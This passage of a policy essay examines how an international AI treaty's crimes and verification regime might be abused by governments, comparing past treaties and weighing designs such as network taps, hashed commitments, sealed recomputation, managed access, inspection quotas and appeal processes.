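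Statistical work gives some support to the view that the duties were mainly an excuse. Dupuy, Ron and Prakash (2016), in *Hands Off My Regime!*, found that 39 of 153 low- and middle-income countries had restricted foreign funding for civil society groups between 1993 and 2012. Countries that received a lot of foreign aid were more likely to do so, particularly after a competitive election. This suggests that the restrictions came more from fear of the opposition than from obedience to FATF. Shor and colleagues (2016), who compared counter-terrorism laws with human rights records from 1981 to 2009, did not find that new laws generally made the records worse. But they looked at abuses such as torture and political imprisonment, so a charity that lost its bank account wouldn't appear in their data.

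The duties do change which laws governments pass, though. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that countries criminalised terrorist financing sooner if FATF had listed them. Some governments presumably gained powers they would not otherwise have created, and passed them on to their successors.

Suppose 30 of 100 governments would pass an abusive law without an international duty, and 40 would pass one with it. All 40 would cite the duty, but it would have caused only ten of the laws. Nobody knows the real numbers. The case histories suggest that the duty causes a small share of the abuse when a police state arrests people at home, because the state already has the powers it needs, and a larger share when the duty leads others to help, such as a foreign bank or the Moroccan police. Even when the duty is only an excuse,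 it is of some use to a government, because the democracies that demanded the law will find it harder to object when the government abuses it.

### Uranium, nerve agents and heroin

The nuclear and chemical weapons treaties also lead to criminal laws. The Chemical Weapons Convention obliges each member to punish the activities it bans. In 2004, the Security Council's Resolution 1540, which is as binding as the 2001 resolution, ordered every state to outlaw the supply of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to groups such as terrorists. Yet it is hard to find a government that has used these laws to imprison its critics on any scale. One reason is that the laws mostly cover particular materials and equipment, such as enriched uranium, that a government's critics are unlikely to have.

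Prosecutors in the United States overreached when they used the 1998 law on chemical weapons against Carol Anne Bond, who had spread irritant chemicals on the car, door and mailbox of a woman pregnant by Bond's husband. The woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb, but Bond was sentenced to six years in prison. The Supreme Court threw out the conviction in 2014, so an open society did correct the mistake, though it took several years.

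Scientists in these fields have also been harmed, mainly through secrecy laws or by being singled out by name. Russia arrested the chemist Vil Mirzayanov in 1992 for revealing a secret nerve agent programme, months before it signed the convention banning such weapons. In 2007, the Security Council named the Iranian physicist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in a sanctions resolution, and in 2020 an attack widely attributed to Israel killed him. Israeli intelligence almost certainly did not need the UN to identify him, but being named on an international list might put a less famous scientist at greater risk.

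Treaties that control materials rather than people can also be used to justify repression, as the drug treaties show. They list the substances they control exactly, but a 1988 UN convention also requires states to criminalise even possession for personal use, as far as their constitutions allow. The UN estimates that about one in five of the world's prisoners is there for a drug offence, and Philippine police acknowledged killing more than 6,000 people in anti-drug operations between 2016 and 2022. Domestic politics had a lot to do with this, as it did with terrorism laws. Still, the nuclear treaties seem to have spared ordinary people largely because so few of them handle nuclear material, while millions of people have drugs at home.

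How intrusive chip controls would be depends on which computers they cover. Only a handful of companies and governments own clusters of 100,000 H100s, as with uranium enrichment plants. A rule that covered home computers would give the police a reason to enter almost any house. Scher and colleagues agree that monitoring consumer computers would be morally undesirable, which is partly why their draft treaty would restrict research.

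### The research ban in the draft AI treaty

That restriction is the part of their draft most like the counter-terrorism cases. It would cover research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or undermine verification. An international Research Controls division would classify this research as either controlled, which governments must monitor and report, or prohibited.

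| Duty in the draft | Closest precedent | Who could be caught |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor large chip clusters | Nuclear inspections | Companies and laboratories |
| Ban research that advances towards superintelligence | Undefined "terrorism" | Any AI researcher, depending on the reading |
| Ban research that undermines verification | Broad cybercrime laws | People who build privacy tools or test the monitoring for flaws |
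| Ban teaching, publishing, funding or hosting prohibited research | Laws on encouraging or financing terrorism | Lecturers, journals, donors |
| Track the jobs of relevant researchers | Watch lists | Anyone who has worked in the field |

The draft is much more careful than the 2001 resolution. It lists the main kinds of restricted research, such as better methods for training general-purpose models and designs for more efficient AI chips. It expressly permits work on applications such as medical diagnosis, and asks for penalties proportionate to the offence. But the treaty body could revise the definitions as conditions changed, and each government would set its own penalties, with no upper limit. A footnote suggests that members might explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Scher thinks penalties could plausibly include prison and lists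 sting operations among possible ways to catch offenders, but leaves open exactly what research to ban.

A lecturer in a closed state might show her students how to train a small model across ten laptops. The draft restricts "distributed or decentralized training methods" that would enable the development of superintelligence outside monitored sites. Any expert would testify that training on ten laptops could not enable this. But if she also writes a blog about corruption, a prosecutor could charge her with teaching prohibited research. The government would have arrested her under some other law anyway, so up to this point the treaty is mostly an excuse.

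The draft treaty would add more to a government's power over a dissident if she fled abroad. It forbids members to host or assist prohibited research, so her government could tell Malaysia or Morocco that sheltering her would breach the treaty. Red notices have given Bahrain and China similar reach. A frightened host government might act before experts had assessed the claim.

The stakes also make excessive bans more likely. Under the model of the charity official, someone who considers allowing dangerous research a million times worse than banning safe research will ban any research with more than a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous. For a treaty meant to prevent human extinction, a million may be too low. The same reasoning applies to an honest official in a democracy.

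Democracies have restricted research in this way before. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the American arms export rules, which treated encryption software as a weapon until 1996. Under those rules, federal investigators pursued the programmer Phil Zimmermann for three years because his email encryption program had spread abroad, where its users included dissidents. They dropped the case without charging him, and the program is now an ordinary privacy tool.

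The argument for the ban is that, without it, more efficient training methods would defeat the limits on chips. Anyone who accepts this and thinks the danger is severe may decide that the ban justifies some wrongful prosecutions. But Scher and colleagues also expect most researchers to obey the law, and suggest that governments begin with funding and publication. Scher guesses that a ban would cut frontier research to 1–10% of its present level, mostly because individuals and companies would comply and investors would withdraw. If so, money and reputation would account for much of the reduction, and it is unclear how much threatening lecturers with prison would add.

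### Wording that would narrow the opening

A clause that obliged states to "prevent the development of dangerous AI" would be the closest copy of the 2001 resolution. China's government could apply it to a model that discusses the Tiananmen massacre, and an American administration could apply it to a model whose politics it disliked. A safer clause would name an act that an outsider can measure:

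> Each party shall make it an offence for an organisation to knowingly train a model using more than 10^24 operations without approval. Nothing in this treaty requires or justifies a penalty for teaching, for publishing, or for reporting a suspected violation.

The figure is the limit above which the draft would prohibit training outright. The word "organisation" excludes students, and "knowingly" protects a cloud company whose customer lied to it. The second sentence sets a maximum as well as a minimum. A government could still jail the lecturer, but it could no longer claim that the treaty required this, and other members would not breach their own obligations by refusing to send her back.

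Several smaller changes would help:

- The treaty body could adjust technical thresholds, but only a formal amendment could create a new crime.
- Members would refuse extradition if the charge looked political, the opposite of what the Security Council asked for in 2001.
- Testing the monitoring system for flaws would be legal, provided the tester reported them.
- An abusive prosecution would itself count as a breach of the treaty, which would raise the cost of excess in the official's calculation.

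None of these safeguards would stop a determined prosecutor. The cybercrime convention already includes a disclaimer that it is not meant to suppress human rights, and exact lists of drugs have not kept people out of prison.

The draft's defenders could rightly object that if narrow wording lets researchers publish more efficient training methods, members will have to keep lowering the limit of 10^24 operations. If efficiency triples each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the limit would have to fall to about 4 × 10^21 after five years, an amount of computing that 16 H100s could do in about three days.

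## Treaty designs that even out the burden and limit abuse

Careful wording can limit the crimes a treaty creates, but inspectors would still have to check data centres, and someone would have to hold the information they collected. Negotiators can judge designs for doing this by whether they reduce the burden on open states, shrink closed states' advantage in concealment, and lower the risk of capture, in which a host government uses the monitoring for its own purposes or stops it from detecting violations.

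The table compares some designs with a treaty of ordinary inspections on equal terms. The entries are judgements.

| Design | Burden on open states | Concealment advantage | Risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential checking by machine | Lower | Unchanged | Mixed |
| Rival inspectors working inside AI companies | Much higher | Little changed | Higher |
| Managed access | Lower | Slightly larger | Little changed |
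| Surprise visits to suspected sites | Slightly higher | Smaller | Little changed |
| Quotas on visits | Lower | Larger if the quota is low | Little changed |
| More visits where less leaks out | Lower | Smaller | Little changed |
| Approval by several parties before any penalty | Little changed | Little changed | Lower |
| Early deletion of data | Lower | Slightly larger | Lower |
| Independent appeal | Slightly lower | Little changed | Lower |

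No single design helps on all three counts, so a treaty would need a combination.

### Checking a computation without seeing it

Confidential checking starts with a cryptographic commitment. A program called a hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the file changes the whole string, and nobody can work back from the string to the file. A company can therefore hand over the string now, reveal the file later, and prove that the file hasn't changed. Before hashing the file, the company would add a random number to it so that a rival couldn't test guesses against the string.

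Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, builds a whole monitoring system on this idea. The working draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff also wrote the draft treaty discussed earlier. If the United States were checking the hypothetical data centre in Guizhou, the system would work roughly like this:

1. Technicians fit a network tap, a device that copies passing data, to the cables between the servers and the outside world. The tap turns the traffic into hashes and sends out only those.
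2. A glass splitter delivers the same hashes to both governments. The Chinese side recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure the tap is sending nothing else.
3. The operator stores the traffic itself, with a log of which job produced which part.
4. Later, the American side picks some hashes at random. The operator must feed the matching data into a sealed set of computers, and fails the check if the data are missing or produce a different hash.
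5. Inside the sealed area, each government's own computers rerun the job, confirm the recorded result, and test whether the treaty allowed it.
6. If both sets of computers agree, a short verdict comes out.

Neither government has to trust the other's chips, which is a great advantage because Beijing is suspicious of American hardware. Both sides need to vet only simple optical parts, such as the splitter, which is little more than two glass fibres fused together.

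Inspectors can also learn a lot from a fairly small number of random checks. If 1% of the recorded jobs belonged to a forbidden run, 300 checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If only 0.1% did, inspectors would need about 3,000 checks for the same chance.

Harack and colleagues would put the sealed computers in a neutral data centre, preferably in a country close to neither side. Both governments would inspect the building and its machines, and nothing would go in or out unless both agreed. The host country could still seize the building by force, so either government could wipe the computers' memory if it feared a raid. Where software couldn't settle a question, human assessors might look at part of the data and answer yes or no, perhaps with a flag that both sides could watch from outside. Because assessors would remember what they saw, Harack and colleagues consider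 banning them from working for governments or AI companies for some years afterwards.

In Cankaya's version, the sealed computers stay inside the inspected data centre, so confidential data never leave it, even in encrypted form. That might be easier to get through Congress, which banned inspectors from sending chemical samples abroad, and it would raise fewer problems under China's rules on exporting data. But the American computers would sit in China, and both sides would need guards and cameras to prevent tampering.

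### How ready the tools are

As of December 2026, the tools were not ready for use in a treaty. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, reported that many of the methods could not yet work at scale. Some AI chips already have confidential computing, which Harack and colleagues would use for one version of their scheme, but it generally can't handle training or running the largest models. Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement mathematically without revealing the data behind it, have historically needed many orders of magnitude more computing than the job they check, though that gap has narrowed quickly in the past two years.

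Engineers have begun to build verification prototypes. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the firm's own pilot, which combines network taps with recomputation on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, is running a testbed in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results, including failures. These are useful steps, but a treaty would have to cover clusters of 100,000 chips, and a rack usually holds a few dozen.

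If governments agreed to pause training now, they would probably have to shut data centres down and watch them with inspectors and satellites, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026). The new verification tools would let the data centres run again. Confidential checking might therefore relieve the United States most, because it has the most computing to lose in a shutdown.

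Researchers disagree about which kind of verification to develop first. One option is inference-only verification, which would check only that chips are running approved, finished models. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most of the effort into this option. Verifying training is arguably harder, but it would allow some training to continue under agreed limits.

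In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue that governments don't need to wait for any of this. They propose that the US and China place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies, with physical access to the hardware and permission to read internal messages, code and work logs. The inspectors could check rules that are hard to check with a network tap, such as a ban on letting AI systems do AI research on their own.

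The plan would expose the companies' trade secrets. Choussat and Khoja consider this tolerable because employees change jobs, spies recruit insiders, and rival states can already steal most of what they want. They may be right about current security at the leading laboratories. But stealing secrets is slow and uncertain, while their plan would hand over nearly all of them at once, along with employees' private messages. In a closed state, inspectors with this access could also learn a great deal about the government, since officials write to companies.

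### Undeclared sites and stored conversations

Confidential checking protects secrets at declared sites but cannot find undeclared ones, because a network tap records only the traffic on the cables it is attached to. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* splits the search for undeclared computing into accounting for all the computing at known data centres and ruling out hidden data centres.

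The closed state therefore keeps its advantage in concealment, which might even matter more. If machines checked every declared cluster closely, a government that wanted to cheat would have more reason to build a secret one. The benefit of machine checks is indirect, since a closed government that worried less about its secrets might declare more sites and admit inspectors to more of them. In the earlier worked case, halving the leakage turned a very narrow range of acceptable inspections into a wide one.

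Storing traffic for inspectors creates a new danger. Inspectors can challenge old records only if the operator has kept them, and longer storage lets inspectors recheck them with better software. At a data centre that runs chatbots, those records would include what users typed. Police could demand them, and the company could no longer reply that it had deleted them.

Open societies have this problem too. In 2025, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that users had deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case. A treaty archive would attract many similar demands for evidence.

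Lui's dispute therefore also concerns privacy. Starting with inference may be easier for engineers, but it is worse for users' privacy because inspectors need records of their conversations. Inspectors who check training mainly need code and training data.

Governments could limit abuse of the stored traffic by requiring operators to delete it early. Storing it for 60 days would cover a month-long forbidden run, plus a month for inspectors to choose their challenges. Inspectors could then no longer recheck older records. A security service could also copy the traffic before the operator deleted it, and foreign inspectors would have little chance of noticing.

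### Filterability as a standard

Daley proposes a design standard he calls filterability. Monitoring should separate the answer about compliance from everything else inspectors might learn, and the inspected party should be able to verify what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed. A promise that inspectors will ignore what they see by accident does not meet this standard. The treaty's technical body would also have to test how much information leaks when someone asks many questions or combines the answers with other data.

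Suppose a sealed system gives 10,000 yes-or-no verdicts a year. At one bit each, they total about 1.25 kilobytes, while the weights of a large model can fill a terabyte, so nobody could steal a model through the verdicts. But a single verdict can be valuable if it reveals whether a certain site trains models on sonar recordings. Negotiators would therefore need to limit the questions as well as the size of the answers.

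By this standard, Cankaya's system does well in theory, because the inspected side can recompute every hash that leaves the building. Chip counts do fairly well, although a complete list would show a rival how much computing power the country could mobilise. Giving human inspectors access to a company's messages fails the standard. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but acknowledges that this doesn't show that verification of a whole treaty would be filterable.

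Filterability also doesn't protect citizens from repression when their own government holds the data, because it only protects the inspected state from its rival. A fuller standard would apply the same test to the host's agencies, assessing what new information each could learn from the monitoring.

### Managed access and surprise visits

For visits by people, the nearest equivalent to a sealed computer is managed access. The host may cover or restrict access to sensitive items but must still show whether it is complying. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host may shroud equipment, remove papers and log off computers during a challenge inspection. Logging off computers does little to hinder a search for nerve agent, but in a data centre it could hide everything inspectors came to check. An AI treaty would need its own list of what hosts may conceal and what inspectors may examine.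 It might let the host blank screens and cover the labels on customers' racks, while guaranteeing that inspectors could count chips, read serial numbers and measure power.

The convention also lets a host ask inspectors to choose a limited number of buildings at random. This can work well for detecting a large violation. If 10 of 100 rooms held undeclared chips, inspectors who picked 20 rooms at random would find at least one of the ten about 90% of the time, and the other 80 rooms would stay closed to them. If only one room held undeclared chips, they would usually miss it.

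Managed access probably helps closed states more, since their inspected sites tend to have more secrets nearby. That is a reason to offer it, because a closed government that can cover its secrets during a visit has less excuse to refuse one.

Challenge inspections are the main treaty tool against undeclared clusters, and their effectiveness depends heavily on the voting rule. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a requested inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not in force, at least 30 of the 51 council members must vote for an inspection. The draft by Scher and colleagues is stricter still and requires unanimity. The chemical weapons rule seems by far the best model for an AI treaty, with the accused state left out of the vote.

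Inspectors also need to gain access before the host can move its chips. In a chemical weapons challenge inspection, the host can have up to about five days after the notice before it must grant access. A server with eight H100 chips weighs roughly 130 kilograms, so a cluster of 100,000 chips has about 1,600 tonnes of servers, or 80 truckloads. Satellites might well detect a move of that size within five days, but a cluster of 10,000 chips would need only eight trucks and could more easily be moved unnoticed.

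Daley wants a fast challenge process because, he argues, learning of a forbidden run after someone has copied the model comes too late to serve as a warning. He also suggests graduated consequences, starting with extra inspections and then perhaps suspending market access. Automated checks would make a gentle first step essential, because ordinary faults would cause false alarms. Cankaya expects a system to screen millions of jobs a day. Even at one million a day, an ordinary fault in one check per million would cause about one false alarm daily.

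### Quotas and unequal visits

A quota limits how often a state must admit inspectors, which limits both the burden and the leakage. It could also avoid the voting problem. If each side could demand, say, five challenge inspections a year without anyone's approval, the limit would discourage it from wasting them on harassment.

Setting the quotas is harder. In the earlier example, equal assurance took two visits to the open state and three to the closed one. But quotas based on the number of declared chips, the most obvious yardstick, would put most visits in the more open country. The United States has roughly 14 million H100 equivalents and China perhaps 2 million, so if inspectors made 32 routine visits in proportion to those numbers, 28 would be in the United States and four in China.

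Two separate quotas might make the arrangement easier to accept. The quota for routine visits to declared sites could be based on the number of chips, and the quota for visits to suspected sites on background detection. With the figures above, the United States would receive 30 visits in total and China seven. China would receive three visits to suspected sites and the United States two, but China would have little reason to complain about the total. American companies would have more reason to complain, though their burden would ease somewhat if machines did most of the routine work.

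Governments have signed agreements with unequal quotas before. The 1992 Treaty on Open Skies obliged the United States to accept up to 42 surveillance flights a year and Portugal up to two. The difference reflected the countries' size, not their trustworthiness.

A quota based on background detection would be more insulting, and nobody has a good way to measure background detection. A press freedom score, for example, is a poor guide to whether anyone would notice a data centre. A wiser design would let every state earn fewer visits by taking the same steps, such as publishing electricity data, opening customs records, or sending engineers abroad for routine interviews. The IAEA did something similar in 2004, when it began to inspect Japan less after concluding that the country had no undeclared nuclear material. When the agency later wanted to tailor inspections to each country more widely,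 Russia objected that the agency's judgements would be subjective and might rest on other governments' intelligence.

The reward would also have to be larger than one fewer inspection. In the earlier example, the closed state would have to triple its background detection, from 20% to 60%, to cut its inspections from three to two. A government that values secrecy would refuse unless the offer included another benefit, such as access to foreign chips.

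### Would a government sign an unequal deal?

Critics of unequal inspection can point to the Cold War. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 for the strength of their verification, using a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre, which studies nuclear disarmament at Uppsala University. The top three were START I (59), New START (57) and the INF Treaty (54), all between Washington and Moscow. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 19. The paper attributes the high scores to political symmetry, meaning that both sides had the same incentive and ability to demand strict checks.

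The 2015 Iran nuclear deal doesn't fit that explanation well. It came fourth, with 49, although inspectors visited only Iran. The other governments lifted sanctions in exchange for access. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is also unequal, because it exempts five nuclear powers from the duties it places on everyone else, yet nearly every country has joined it. India called the treaty discriminatory, refused to join, and built nuclear weapons.

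Governments sign unequal deals when they get something in return or have little to lose. China is much stronger than Iran was, so it would want more in return. The scores depend on weights that Wan and colleagues chose, but no reasonable weighting would put the biological convention near the top.

### Who inspects, and who can object

Under a treaty, one government's officials can check another's sites, or an international body can do it. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, uses the same database to classify 99 verification mechanisms from 31 agreements.

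| | Bilateral agreements | Multilateral agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Parties inspect each other | 58 of 61 mechanisms (95%) | 53% |
| A body created by the treaty inspects | Rare | 26% |
| An existing outside body inspects | Rare | 21% |

If the United States and China followed this pattern, Chinese officials would inspect American laboratories and American officials would inspect Chinese ones. Each side would trust its own inspectors, and no international secretariat would hold a file on every engineer. But inspections would also let a company's most dangerous rival into its laboratories.

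International bodies ran 9 of the 13 challenge mechanisms in the data but only 21% of all mechanisms. They tended to have access to wider areas, while inspectors working for their own governments examined particular items in depth. Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with bilateral arrangements and building an international inspectorate over the longer term. However, the data cover what treaties provide for, not what happened, and a body with broad inspection rights may seldom get to use them. The chemical convention's challenge inspections, for example, have long gone unused.

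Another team coded 128 agreements from the centre's database for the power to inspect, the burden of complying, and the power to contest a finding. The first two rose almost together, but the power to contest lagged behind both. Broader treaties had more consultation and weaker inspections. The coding shows only whether a clause exists, so it can't show who bears the burden. Even so, it suggests that negotiators who copy past treaties will create strong inspection powers but weak rights of appeal.

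An AI treaty should allow appeals by a government accused of cheating, a company that believes inspectors leaked its secrets, and an engineer whose name is in a file. The engineer's appeal is the most unusual and probably the most useful against abuse. The UN Security Council created a similar process in 2009 by establishing an ombudsperson for people on its al-Qaida sanctions list. If the ombudsperson recommends removing a name, it comes off after 60 days unless every member of the sanctions committee disagrees or one of them takes the case to the Council. An engineer in a closed state might still be afraid to file a complaint, so relatives and colleagues abroad should have the right to file one on the engineer's behalf.

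### Keeping the host's hands off the system

The simplest way to limit what a host agency can do with data is to withhold the data from it. A ministry needs to know where chips are and who owns them, but it doesn't need a list of the people who program them. Inspectors could keep their interview notes outside the country, and a treaty could forbid host agencies to ask for them. Courts and journalists might notice if an agency in an open state broke such rules, but probably nobody would in a closed one, so rules about the use of data would protect people there much less than not collecting it.

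Monitoring hardware that can also switch chips off needs stronger protection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. For example, the United States, China and three neutral countries could each hold a digital key, with four of the five keys needed to stop a chip, so neither Washington nor Beijing could act alone. But if the treaty required both the American and Chinese keys, either country could cheat and block its own punishment. If it didn't, the other four keyholders could vote to shut down either country's chips, a risk both governments would find intolerable.

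A treaty could avoid that choice by leaving out the switch. The monitors would report, and governments would decide on penalties by the usual political means. Enforcement would be slower, but the system would be less useful to a government that wanted to shut down a rival's or critic's computers.

### A treaty among democracies alone

Some of these difficulties would shrink if a treaty included only open societies. In June 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a coalition of democracies that would coordinate its rules on AI, share chips among its members and keep them from adversaries. The members would have broadly similar courts and privacy laws, and much of their computing would already be visible, so they could probably verify one another's compliance fairly easily.

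The objection is that such a coalition would leave out the states that most need checking. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, argues that verifiers need to see where the risks are, and that countries are more likely to obey rules they helped to write. He points out that the nuclear age produced alliances but also the IAEA, which inspects rivals as well as friends. China's 2 million H100 equivalents would be enough for 20 clusters of 100,000 each. If the coalition restrained itself while China did not, its members would soon notice that they were giving up their lead.

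Amodei also sees universal membership as a later goal. Members of a coalition could first test network taps and sealed computers on one another, where a leak would do less harm, and then bring working equipment to a later negotiation. But China might distrust tools it had no part in designing. Shih and colleagues, a group of American and Chinese researchers, recommend research on verification that both countries can trust, which would be slower to organise but might save time later.

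In August 2026, *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on a leaked State Department letter warning 35 partner countries that they could not belong to both American and Chinese AI initiatives. But the next month, the United States agreed to keep talking to China about AI's risks, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

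Scher and colleagues would build their treaty around the United States and China from the start. This would cover most of the world's AI computing and address the hardest case first, but it would also give two governments most of the power over everyone else's inspections. Ryan would instead begin at the UN General Assembly, with the countries most exposed to biological and cyber attacks helping to set the standards. Judging by past treaties, his version would win wider consent but produce weaker inspections. The two designs could be combined if the United States and China inspected each other under their own agreement, while a broader body heard appeals and handled challenges in third countries such as Malaysia, where Chinese companies rent American chips.
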